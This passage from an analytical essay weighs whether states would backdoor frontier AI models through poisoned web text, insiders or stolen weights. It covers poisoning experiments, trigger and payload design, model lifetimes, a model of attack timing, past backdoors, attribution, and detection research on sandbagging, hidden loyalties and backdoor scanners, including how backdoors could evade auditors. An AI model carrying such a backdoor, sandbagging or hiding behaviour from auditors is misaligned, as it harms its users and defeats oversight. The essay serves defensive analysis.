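It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for a payload more useful than gibberish. If a frontier model trains on an illustrative 20 trillion tokens and the share matters, 0.1% means about 100 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used, whereas half a million would be enough if only the number matters. Their experiment can't settle this, because they trained every model on the same amount of text.

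The payload may be the biggest gap in the evidence. A backdoored agent in the experiment had to reproduce one fixed command. In Banerjee and Aarne's story about 2028, the agent writes subtle bugs that fit whatever program it is working on, which is much harder to learn from scattered documents. Hu and colleagues call this possibility particularly worrying and say they haven't shown it. *Sleeper Agents* did produce models that wrote vulnerable code on a trigger, but by training them directly to do it. In these experiments, researchers have so far planted the payload that would be most valuable to a state only with inside access, not through public text.

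### How would the state know that it had worked?

A state that publishes poisoned text gets no confirmation that a developer has trained on it. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the model's design, the rest of its training data, how the developer will train it later, or what software will surround the agent. They also assume that the poison reaches the training data, which a real attacker could only hope for. If the backdoor doesn't work, the developer's crawler may have missed the pages, the filters may have removed them, the model may not have learned the behaviour, or later training may have erased it. The attacker can't tell which, so it doesn't know what to change next time.

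A state could rehearse the attack by training its own model. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which any serious intelligence service can afford many times over. But the state would have to guess the developer's filters and methods, and even if it guessed correctly, the result would still depend heavily on chance. Hu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed, and the final attack success rate for the natural trigger, within 32 tries, ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. A backdoor that worked well in rehearsal might therefore work much less often in the real model.

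Once the model is on sale, the state can open an account and try the trigger, so even an outsider can get some feedback. A clear success would be good evidence that the backdoor works, at least if the payload is as recognisable as a fixed command. Failure would be harder to interpret. With a 1.8% chance of success per try, 100 independent tries would all fail about 16% of the time, and a false negative is more likely than that because successes are concentrated in a few prompts. Each test also leaves the trigger in the developer's records.

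The public product may not behave like the copy that the target uses. A ministry's version can have different instructions, different tools and extra training. The state could confirm that the backdoor exists in the public product and still not know whether it would fire in the target's copy.

An attacker can tell when some payloads fire. If an agent at the target downloads a program from the attacker's server, the attacker sees the connection, although the target's security staff may see it too. Slanted advice and flawed code produce no such signal, and if the state finds a flaw in the target's software, it may be an ordinary mistake rather than a result of the backdoor. A government that relied on a backdoor in a crisis would therefore never have seen it work on the actual target, unless it had already used it there.

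### Did one person backdoor DeepSeek?

Even a successful test on a released model doesn't prove that planted text caused the result. This is the main problem with the claim that Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne state the claim as fact and use it as their evidence that such attacks are already happening. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post that Pliny co-wrote and that appeared on the website of 0DIN, which sells AI security services.

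Pliny the Liberator keeps a public repository of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals, for more than 25 models. The post reports that a prompt mentioning Pliny by name got DeepSeek's R1 to ignore its guardrails when R1 had no live internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the repository, and they call the prompt's success confirmation of data poisoning.

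They had a prompt that worked and a possible explanation for why, but they didn't confirm the explanation. They don't report having access to DeepSeek's training data or trying the prompt on a comparison model. A simple check would have been to run the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If it had worked just as well, the repository wouldn't explain the result.

There are other explanations. Almost any jailbreak may have worked on R1. This is plausible because even DeepSeek's most secure model resisted a common jailbreak poorly in CAISI's tests. Or R1's training data may have included news stories and social media posts about Pliny, and R1 may have imitated the models in those stories when asked to. In that case the training data did matter, even though nobody had planted anything in it.

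Live search could also explain the DeepSeek result. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports a similar claim by Pliny about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. By his own account, that jailbreak used the model's search tool to fetch text he had put on the internet months earlier, which is prompt injection rather than poisoning. Figueroa and Pliny say the DeepSeek prompt didn't depend on a live connection, but they don't describe how they checked.

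DeepSeek may well have collected a popular public repository, and R1 may have learned something from it. That is a much weaker claim than Banerjee and Aarne's, and the post doesn't establish even that. Its evidence has the same weakness as the story about Grok 4, in which people inferred what was in the training data from a prompt that worked.

Even if the DeepSeek claim were true, it would be a poor model for a state operation. The prompt affected only the person who typed it, whose chatbot stopped refusing his requests. A state would need the trigger to appear in other people's work and the payload to harm them, and the DeepSeek story includes neither.

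## How long is the wait, and what do earlier backdoors show?

Stolen weights are useful almost at once, while a state that publishes poisoned text has to wait for a developer to release a model trained on it. The state then has to use the backdoor before the developer withdraws the model. AI companies publish enough dates to estimate roughly how long this takes.

### The calendar of a backdoor

Poisoned text has to be online before the developer stops collecting training data. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the company trained Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on data up to January 2026. It released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so poisoned text it collected in late January could have reached customers in under three months.

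Poison published in February would have missed all three models. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026, apparently the knowledge cutoff, for four later models. The earliest of these, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September, so the February poison might have taken seven months to reach a released model.

Seven months isn't long for an intelligence service, but it is close to the best case. Placing enough pages to matter takes time, and a crawler then has to find them. If the attempt fails, the state has to wait for another round of data collection and another release.

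Inside access shortens the wait between planting a backdoor and having it take effect. An insider who alters post-training data can act after the developer has finished collecting web text. Substituted weights take effect once the servers load them. In both cases the state does most of its waiting beforehand, while it recruits the insider or breaks in.

If one state steals a model's weights on the day another publishes poisoned data, the thief's advantage would be gone after four to six months, going by the earlier worked example. A backdoored model may not have been released by then. Theft therefore suits a state that needs something now, while a backdoor is useful mainly to a state that expects to need something later, and only if the backdoor is still there when it does.

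### How long does a model stay in service?

The table combines release dates with withdrawal dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent list. The withdrawal dates apply to each company's API, which other businesses use to build its models into their own products.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn, or due to be | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
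| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 14 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |

People who use a chatbot directly lose access much sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 in *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. Releasebot, which collects software announcements, dates that model's removal from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex to 14 October, less than six months later, in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

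Many users switch to newer models before they have to. When GPT-6 arrived, ChatGPT automatically moved users who had selected "Latest" to it, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept that model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026, six to ten weeks apart, so a programming team that always took the newest one would have used each of the first four for no more than ten weeks.

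The most valuable targets may be slower to replace their models. A ministry that spent a year getting one model approved for sensitive work won't want to replace it ten weeks later. OpenAI sometimes lets developers keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for some of the Claude models they host. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep it for as long as it likes.

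Leaks and slanted advice stop when the target changes models, but the flawed code that the old model wrote remains. A coding model that was popular for ten weeks could therefore give a state access for years if nobody finds the flaws.

### Would the next model inherit the backdoor?

Developers don't always train a new version from scratch. The Next Web's headline *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that the versions in between reused an older base, a model that had already been pretrained. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so OpenAI may have built its new releases on one base for more than a year.

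Anthropic's dates suggest something similar, though less clearly. The company gives August 2025 as the end of the training data for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The three models may share a base, Anthropic may have trained them separately on much the same text, or the matching dates may be a coincidence.

If a new version reuses a backdoored base, the backdoor only has to survive the new post-training. In the closest evidence, the supplier experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the buyer's further training weakened the backdoors but didn't remove them. This makes inheritance plausible, but the experiment used much smaller models and two versions of an artificial backdoor. There is no public evidence of a backdoor passing from one commercial frontier model to the next.

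When a developer trains a new base model, the backdoor in the old weights is lost. The poison may still be on the web or in the developer's stored data, though, and the new model could learn the same behaviour from it. The state would again be unsure of success, and the poison would have to get past filters that have probably improved. Hu and colleagues got very different results from training runs that differed only in the random seed, so success with one model wouldn't guarantee success with the next.

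A new model might also learn from its predecessor's answers. A backdoor with a rare trigger would seldom show itself in those answers, so there would be little for the new model to copy. A broad one might spread this way, because the old model's flawed code would end up in public repositories and the developer's own training examples. But the new model might then write the flaws for everyone, with no trigger, and tests would be more likely to catch it. (Whether a secretly loyal model could pass on its loyalty deliberately is another matter.)

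Suppose, for illustration, that a backdoor has a 90% chance of going unnoticed for a year, and that the target has a one in three chance of still using an affected model by then. The backdoor then has a 30% chance of being usable after a year, which makes it a poor basis for a plan that depends on a crisis at an unknown date.

### When should a state use what it has?

A state with a working backdoor has to decide whether to use it now or save it. Using it may expose it, but waiting risks losing it before it is ever used. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) gives a simple mathematical model of this choice for any "cyber resource", such as an unknown flaw in a target's software.

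The model has five ingredients:

- The stakes, s, are how much the attacker would gain by using the resource this year. The attacker knows this year's stakes but only the odds for future years.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does use it.
- The discount, w, reduces the value of later gains. At w = 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now.
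- The threshold, T, is the lowest stakes at which the attacker will use the resource.

The value of the resource, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [E(s | s ≥ T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

Here Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold, and E(s | s ≥ T) is the average gain when they do. The left half covers years when the attacker uses the resource. The attacker collects the gain and still has the resource next year with probability S. The right half covers years when the attacker waits, and the resource survives with probability P.

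V appears on both sides, so it takes some rearranging to get an answer:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × E(s | s ≥ T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose that each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, that w = 0.9, and that S = 0.1, so using the backdoor nearly always ruins it. With a threshold of 4, the attacker acts in half of all years and gains an average of 5 each time. If P = 0.95, the value is 2.5 ÷ 0.5275, or about 4.74. The table shows this value for every threshold at three levels of persistence, with the best result in each column in bold. The values of P and S are illustrative.

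| Threshold | P = 0.95 | P = 0.7 | P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always use it) | 3.85 | 3.85 | **3.85** |
| 2 | 4.26 | 4.07 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 4.58 | **4.11** | 3.53 |
| 4 | **4.74** | 3.91 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 3.33 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 3.67 | 2.17 | 1.32 |

A state should use a short-lived backdoor sooner, and for lower stakes, than a long-lasting one. With a long-lasting backdoor, it should wait for stakes of at least 4. At P = 0.7, the threshold falls to 3. At P = 0.3, the figure from the inheritance example, the state should use the backdoor immediately, whatever the stakes.

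A state that wants a backdoor as insurance against a future crisis may never get to use it. If it saves the backdoor for a 6, the chance that it ever uses it is 80% when P = 0.95, 40% when P = 0.7 and 22% when P = 0.3.

The biggest international crises matter far more than the rest, so rolls of a die are a poor model of them. Axelrod and Iliev therefore also consider payoffs that double at each step: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The best threshold in the example is then 16 for the most persistent backdoor, 8 for the middle one and 4 for the least persistent. So a state might hold back even a short-lived backdoor from trivial uses, but waiting for the largest payoff would still be a mistake.

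The discount for delay matters less than the risk of failure. A year's delay reduces the operation's value by a tenth, whereas a 6% chance of success, as in the illustration at the start, reduces its expected value by 94%. A patient government can wait, but waiting does not improve the chance of success.

The same model predicts that attackers will act sooner if more effort goes into looking for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that, over three years, other people rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of vulnerabilities found in Chrome and Firefox, which would put P close to 1. Those figures predate AI tools that search for bugs. If such tools find planted flaws faster, a state that has filled foreign software with them has a reason to exploit them early.

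Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to several real cases. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four previously unknown flaws, so it probably had low persistence, but it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high, and the attackers apparently used the worm as soon as they could, as the model predicts.

In September 2010, China cut off exports of rare-earth materials during a dispute over Japan's detention of a trawler captain, the opposite of what it should have done under the model. China supplied 97% of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days, and then Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere. In a minor dispute, China had used up a threat that might have lasted for years.

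These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, since Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence and stealth after they knew what had happened. The rare-earths case also shows that governments don't always wait when they should. A government could likewise use a backdoor too early if one agency wanted it for everyday spying and another was saving it for a war.

The model fits an AI backdoor imperfectly, because it assumes that the attacker has a working resource and decides when to use it. A state that has only published poisoned text may not know whether it has a backdoor. And if the trigger occurs naturally in the target's files, the backdoor fires whenever the trigger appears, regardless of the stakes. The state can choose when the backdoor fires only if it inserts the trigger itself.

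Retirement is also more abrupt than a constant P suggests. A backdoor in a hosted model may be fairly safe until the shutdown date and useless the day after. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days. The attacker can read these notices too, and as the date approaches it should accept lower stakes for using the backdoor, because it has fewer later opportunities to save it for.

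### Four earlier backdoors

States have used backdoors for decades in cipher machines, encryption standards and ordinary software. The table covers four of the best-known cases.

| Case | Delay before use | Exposed | Known to be exploited | How it ended | Who was blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG (cipher machines) | Short once customers had the machines | Governments in more than 120 countries | Many governments, no full count | Sold off in 2018, exposed in 2020 | The CIA and West German intelligence |
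| Dual_EC_DRBG in Juniper firewalls | Unknown; intruders changed the code in 2012 | Users of the affected firewalls, no reliable count | No public count | Juniper found the change in 2015 | An unnamed government; press reports say a Chinese group |
| SolarWinds (network software) | About six months from break-in to malicious update | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 companies and nine US agencies | A victim found it in December 2020 | Russia's foreign intelligence service |
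| XZ Utils (compression software) | More than two years to plant it | Mostly users of test versions of Linux | None known | An engineer found it within five weeks | No state officially named |

**Crypto AG** was a Swiss company that sold machines for encrypting government messages. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's BND had secretly bought the company in 1970. By then it was selling a machine whose workings the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. The owners weakened the encryption so that their codebreakers could read what customers sent. In the 1980s, these machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

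Some customers became suspicious, including Argentina after the Falklands War. A company representative told Argentine officials that the Americans had broken a different, outdated device, and Argentina kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing of the arrangement, and held him for nine months. The operation still continued for another quarter of a century.

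A state that controlled the developer of a popular open-weight model would be in a similar position. It would also miss rivals that distrusted the developer, just as the CIA missed the Soviet Union and China, which distrusted Crypto AG and never bought its machines. The main difference is that models are replaced faster. A foreign ministry might keep a cipher machine for many years, and the CIA could confirm that the weakness still worked by decoding the next message it intercepted.

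**Dual_EC_DRBG** generates the random numbers that encryption depends on. The US standards agency NIST approved it in 2006. It uses two fixed constants, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose them could hold a secret number that made the output predictable. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 pointed to the NSA, and NIST then told people to stop using the method.

Juniper Networks, an American company, built Dual_EC_DRBG into its firewalls with its own constant. In 2012 intruders replaced that constant with theirs, which let them decrypt traffic they intercepted. Juniper had believed that a second generator protected the output, but Checkoway and colleagues found in 2016 that a bug had prevented this. Reuters reported in 2020 that Juniper had told members of Congress an unnamed government was responsible. A year later Bloomberg's sources named APT5, a group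 linked to China.

The generator was already in the product, so the intruders only had to change one constant. The equivalent for an AI model would be a second state learning another's trigger and using it. That might be easier than the Juniper attack. To read Juniper's traffic, an outsider needed a secret number that never appeared in the traffic, whereas a trigger phrase appears in the model's input every time someone uses it, and anyone who recognises it can copy it.

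**SolarWinds** sells software that large organisations use to manage their networks. Attackers got into the company's systems by September 2019, and from March 2020 customers installed an official update that contained the attackers' code. The code lay dormant for up to two weeks, then sent information about the customer's network to the attackers' servers. The attackers could then choose which customers to break into further, and they pursued only about 0.6% of the organisations that had received the update.

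The backdoored SolarWinds update, like a popular AI model, went to far more organisations than the attackers cared about. Their code sent back information showing which organisations it had reached, which a backdoored model can do only if it has a way to send data out. The operation ended when the security company FireEye investigated the theft of its own tools and traced it to the update. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's SVR and imposed sanctions.

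**XZ Utils** is a free compression program found in most versions of Linux. According to The Intercept (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project since at least late 2021 and gained its developers' trust. Jia Tan eventually became able to publish new versions. BTW Media reports that, according to the project's security record, this account created and signed the two backdoored releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The backdoor could have given control of affected machines, but only to someone with the attacker's private key.

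The first of those releases appeared in February 2024. Five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, looked into why, and found the backdoor. It hadn't yet reached the stable versions of Linux that most organisations run. The patience and skill involved made many experts suspect a state, but no government is publicly known to have named one. BTW Media reports that the project still describes the incident as under investigation.

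Of the four, XZ Utils is the closest to a poisoned model in its timing, with a long wait followed by a short life. It also shows that an unintended side effect can expose a backdoor. The backdoored coding model in the supplier experiment had a far more obvious side effect, a sharp loss of coding ability. XZ Utils was easier to repair than a model would be, because engineers could read the malicious code and return to a version from before it was added. A developer that found a backdoor in a model might not know when the poison entered the training data, and so might not know which earlier model was clean.

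These four cases were all discovered, so they provide little evidence of how often such operations succeed. Crypto AG's customers used weakened machines for decades before the public had proof, and there may be others like it. The XZ Utils attackers worked for more than two years and, as far as anyone knows, gained nothing.

Three of the four groups certainly had, or would have had, a direct way to check that their backdoor worked on a real target. Crypto AG's owners could read the messages, the SolarWinds intruders received reports from each network, and the XZ Utils attackers could have tried their key on any machine they could reach. The Juniper intruders could also check, once they had intercepted some traffic. All four groups could wait to see who had installed the product before choosing their victims, which a state relying on poisoned text and a natural trigger can't do.

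## Would the state be found out and blamed?

Before a victim can blame a state for a backdoor, somebody has to notice that the model behaves oddly, establish that the behaviour was deliberate, and trace it to a government. Investigations can stall at any of these steps. For example, nobody has publicly traced the XZ Utils backdoor to a government.

Deniability protects a state from punishment much better than it keeps a backdoor working, because a developer may retrain or retire a badly behaved model without ever learning what was wrong with it. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody notices a backdoor 60% of the time, that investigators recognise half of those cases as deliberate, and that they trace a third of the deliberate ones to the right state. The state then has a 60% chance of losing the backdoor but only a 10% chance of being correctly blamed.

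### What each option leaves behind

A thief who copies weights has to break into the developer's systems and move a very large file out, and both steps can leave records. The copy itself is also evidence if the developer can test it. Banerjee says a developer could easily recognise its own model if the thief published it or sold access to it. For example, the developer could train the model in advance to react to a secret passphrase, which would be a harmless backdoor for catching thieves. But if a state runs the copy on an isolated network, the developer can't test it, and the only evidence is whatever records the theft left.

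A state can poison a model through public text without breaking in anywhere, and Banerjee and Aarne say that the poison leaves no obvious traces in the finished model. But the text had to be public for a crawler to find it, and the state can't delete the copies that web archives and developers have kept. Investigators who know the trigger can search those copies for it. If the trigger is a strange string of characters, they may find every poisoned page, along with the dates and the accounts that posted them, but a search for something common, such as the name of a ministry, will also return many innocent pages.

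The accounts may be fake, so finding them doesn't identify the people behind them. But in a campaign of hundreds of thousands of posts, the state has many chances to make a mistake, such as reusing an address or a payment method from another operation. Investigators also need to know whether the developer trained on the pages they found. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of what data they used and where it came from, and consider such safeguards badly underdeveloped.

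An insider is easier to trace. If the developer logs changes to its private training data, it can see who made them, and Banerjee and Aarne note that the simpler methods leave the trigger in the data as plain text. Banerjee, writing separately, expects attackers to have a company's own AI research agents do the technical work, which would leave the insider's instructions in the chat logs. This evidence identifies an employee, but the employee's link to a government can be as hard to prove as it was in Linwei Ding's case.

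| Source of evidence | What investigators may find | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Records of the break-in, or a copy the developer recognises | The intruders, or whoever runs the copy |
| Attack on an application | The malicious message or package, and the server that received the data | Whoever controlled the server |
| Poisoned public text | Archived pages with dates and account names | The accounts, and perhaps the people behind them |
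| Insider tampering | Access records and altered data | One employee |
| A backdoor in use | Stolen data on its way out, or break-ins through planted flaws | The intruders, and perhaps whoever benefits |

The last row applies no matter how the state planted the backdoor. A flaw in a bank's software is no use until somebody breaks in through it, and that break-in leaves the same kinds of traces as any other. Slanted advice is the exception, because the state doesn't have to do anything after the model gives it.

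### Is a faulty answer a good alibi?

The usual argument for deniability is that a planted bug looks like an ordinary mistake, which is true of any one bug. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that innocent failures in building a model can also produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. CrowdStrike found a suspicious pattern in DeepSeek's code but thought sabotage unlikely.

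The alibi is weaker for the model as a whole, because investigators can give it the same tasks thousands of times, with and without a suspected trigger. Suppose an agent normally leaves a serious flaw in 2% of tasks and the trigger raises this to 10%. In 300 tasks of each kind, investigators would expect about 6 flaws without the trigger and 30 with it, a gap roughly four times the sampling error. If the trigger raises the rate only to 2.2%, they would need about 165,000 tasks of each kind to see the difference as clearly. A state can therefore make its backdoor easier to deny by planting fewer flaws, but it then has fewer to exploit.

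This test works only if the investigators have a trigger to try. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning (such as the year being 2028) rather than by an exact string. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. So the secrecy of the trigger may protect the state more than the bugs' ordinary appearance does.

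Repeated use erodes that secrecy. If intruders get into a dozen companies through the same unusual flaw, investigators will look for what the companies have in common, which will include the coding agent that wrote the flawed software. They can then test that agent on the companies' own files, which probably contain the trigger. A state that stops after one break-in is much safer from discovery, but it will have done a great deal of work for that single break-in.

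It is also hard for a state to choose a trigger that makes a backdoor look accidental without making itself a suspect. If a meaningless string makes a model write flawed code, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation, unless the developer put the string there as a fingerprint. But the string doesn't reveal who chose it. If the name of a Taiwanese ministry has the same effect, it could be an accident of training, but most people would suspect Beijing.

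Suppose investigators begin with five equally likely states, and a trigger containing the ministry's name is ten times as likely if the ministry's own state is responsible as if any of the others is. That state's probability rises from 20% to about 71%, which is enough to direct an investigation but probably not to justify sanctions. The trigger is weaker evidence if investigators think a rival might have chosen it to frame that state. If it is only three times as likely, the probability rises to about 43%.

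Attackers sometimes plant false leads. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features copied from North Korean hacking tools. Researchers at Kaspersky worked out that somebody had forged them, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. A misleading trigger would be even easier to produce, because it is only text. But a trigger chosen to frame China has to appear where China would have targets, and the real attacker's targets may be elsewhere. That wouldn't matter to a state that only wanted to start a quarrel between two others.

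### Can auditors find a backdoor?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested human auditors. One team trained five models, two of which performed below their real ability in tests unless given a password. This is close to a backdoor in reverse, since the bad behaviour is the default and the password switches it off. A second team had to find those two models without knowing what the first team had done.

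After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the cheating models and flagged all three innocent ones, which the first team had given harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives. In a second phase of 80 hours, the auditors could also train the models. They found the cheating model they had missed but still got three of the five wrong.

The test involved only one team and five models, so the result isn't a reliable detection rate. The false alarms matter as much as the missed model. If auditors flag every odd behavior, the developer will learn to ignore their warnings, and it can't accuse a foreign government on the basis of them.

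Automatic scanning has done better, though under easier conditions. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for models whose weights the defender holds. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gets the model to produce 510 pieces of text, searches them for recurring fragments, and checks which fragments change the model's internal behaviour in ways typical of a trigger. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload in advance.

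The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It didn't always need to find the exact trigger, because many of the backdoors also responded to part of it.

These are good results, but several conditions limit what they mean for a state's backdoor:

- The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.
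- The researchers studied backdoors that came from direct fine-tuning on poisoned examples. A model may not memorise poison as strongly when it is scattered through pretraining text.
- The triggers were mostly fixed strings. The scanner may miss one that depends on context.
- In the insecure-code test, a trigger counted only if it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. A backdoor that raised the rate from 2% to 2.2% would pass.

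The scanner also needs the model's files, so a ministry can scan an open-weight model on its own machines but has to rely on the developer to scan a model it uses through the developer's service.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a much lower false-alarm rate would be a problem for a large public repository. If ten of its 10,000 models have backdoors, and the scanner catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, somebody will have to investigate about 109 models, of which about 100 are clean.

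A newer detector has been tested on triggers closer to those a state might choose. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary requests. They then look for requests where the two models still differ, since the clean model never learned the hidden behaviour. One of their test backdoors politically slanted the model's answers only when the user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position.

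The detector ranked 518 groups of test requests by how suspicious they looked. For the federal backdoor, the top ten scored 0.32, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02. That would give an auditor a real lead, although it was the weakest result among the four backdoors the researchers built themselves. They had also made sure that the test requests included a few on topics close to the triggers. They expect any large collection to include such requests, but an auditor whose collection had fewer of them might do worse.

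A backdoor may be easier to detect when it is triggered than beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple detectors that use a model's activations to identify when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they distinguished these moments from ordinary ones almost perfectly. According to the paper, they may not work on another family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade them.

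### Do defenders have the advantage?

Banerjee is fairly hopeful about detection. He argues that defenders have several advantages against an AI with a secret loyalty that they lack against one that goes wrong by accident. Most of his arguments also apply to simpler backdoors, but they are weaker when the attacker is a state.

He suggests that developers could plant the same kind of backdoor themselves and study the signs it leaves. Microsoft's researchers did this when they built 45 backdoored models to develop and test their scanner. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, because a method of planting a backdoor may not come with a method of finding it. The claim is weaker still if the state has secretly developed its own method. The state can also download any published detector and try it on its own test models.

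He adds that attackers usually want to know whether their backdoor works, so somebody has to be able to detect it. That is true, but the state already knows the trigger, while the developer has to search for it.

Banerjee's argument for comparing models from different companies is stronger. An attacker would have to infiltrate each company separately, so if one company's model has been subverted, the others probably haven't been. A government could have three companies' models review the same code or answer the same policy question, then investigate where they disagree. This fails if one attacker gets into every company or if, as Banerjee thinks more likely than not, one company gets so far ahead that no other model can check its work.

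His argument doesn't cover poisoned public text. Several developers collect much of the same web, so one campaign could put the same backdoor into several companies' models without breaking into any of them. The models might then give the same slanted answer or miss the same bug. They probably wouldn't all learn the backdoor equally well, since filters and training differ, but a buyer who treats three companies' models as independent checks could be overconfident. Comparing models is much better protection against an insider at one developer.

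Banerjee also points out that there are few plausible suspects. He counts about 25 high-priority people or offices whom a model might secretly serve, or 500 to 2,000 if he includes every technical insider at the frontier companies. Auditors could test a model for favouritism towards each of them.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, give some idea of how well such audits work. They planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was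 22.2%.

Those figures cover all 14 behaviours, and the investigator didn't start with a list of suspects, so an auditor looking specifically for loyalty to Russia might do better. But every model in the test had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the investigator would accuse a clean model.

A short list of suspects helps most when a backdoor makes the model give slanted advice, because the slant has to favour somebody. It helps much less when the backdoor makes the model write flawed code, which favours no country. There may be only four states worth worrying about, but each could choose from an enormous number of triggers.

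Finally, Banerjee argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once, since a company can fire a disloyal researcher, prosecutors can charge him, and no other frontier developer will hire him. He concedes that this works less well against states. Chinese intelligence officers, for example, are unlikely to appear in an American court. A state that loses one recruit can look for another, and it keeps whatever it learned about planting backdoors.

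Even so, the discovery would harm more than the one operation. Every developer could search its models and training data for the same trigger, and archived copies of the poisoned data might lead investigators to other campaigns by the same people. The state would have to develop new methods and use them against developers that were now looking for it.

### Would tampering bring a harsher response than theft?

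Governments tolerate a good deal of spying, partly because they all do it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, although the method used may. In 2015, after hackers took personnel records on about 22 million people from the US government, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, called China the leading suspect. He expressed some admiration for the hackers and said the United States would have done the same if it could.

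States' formal commitments are stricter about damage than about spying. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms at the United Nations. Under these norms, states should not knowingly damage another state's critical infrastructure, and they should try to prevent harmful hidden functions in technology products, a description that fits a backdoor quite well. None of the norms prohibits spying.

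Stealing weights is not clearly a tolerated form of spying, because the United States distinguishes between stealing government secrets and stealing from companies for commercial gain. In September 2015, China agreed that neither government would steal from companies for commercial gain. A state that stole a frontier model could say it wanted the model for its intelligence service, but the victim would still be a company that had lost a very expensive product. Banerjee thinks it would hurt a state diplomatically if the world knew it had stolen a frontier model, and expects developers to tighten their security afterwards.

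The response to tampering may depend on what the backdoor could have done as well as what it did. When the White House announced sanctions over SolarWinds, it complained that Russia had gained the ability to disrupt thousands of systems as well as spy on them. It also objected to the cost of the clean-up for private companies. The operation was espionage as far as anyone could tell, but the victims couldn't be sure the intruders would stop there. A backdoored coding agent would raise the same doubt about far more software.

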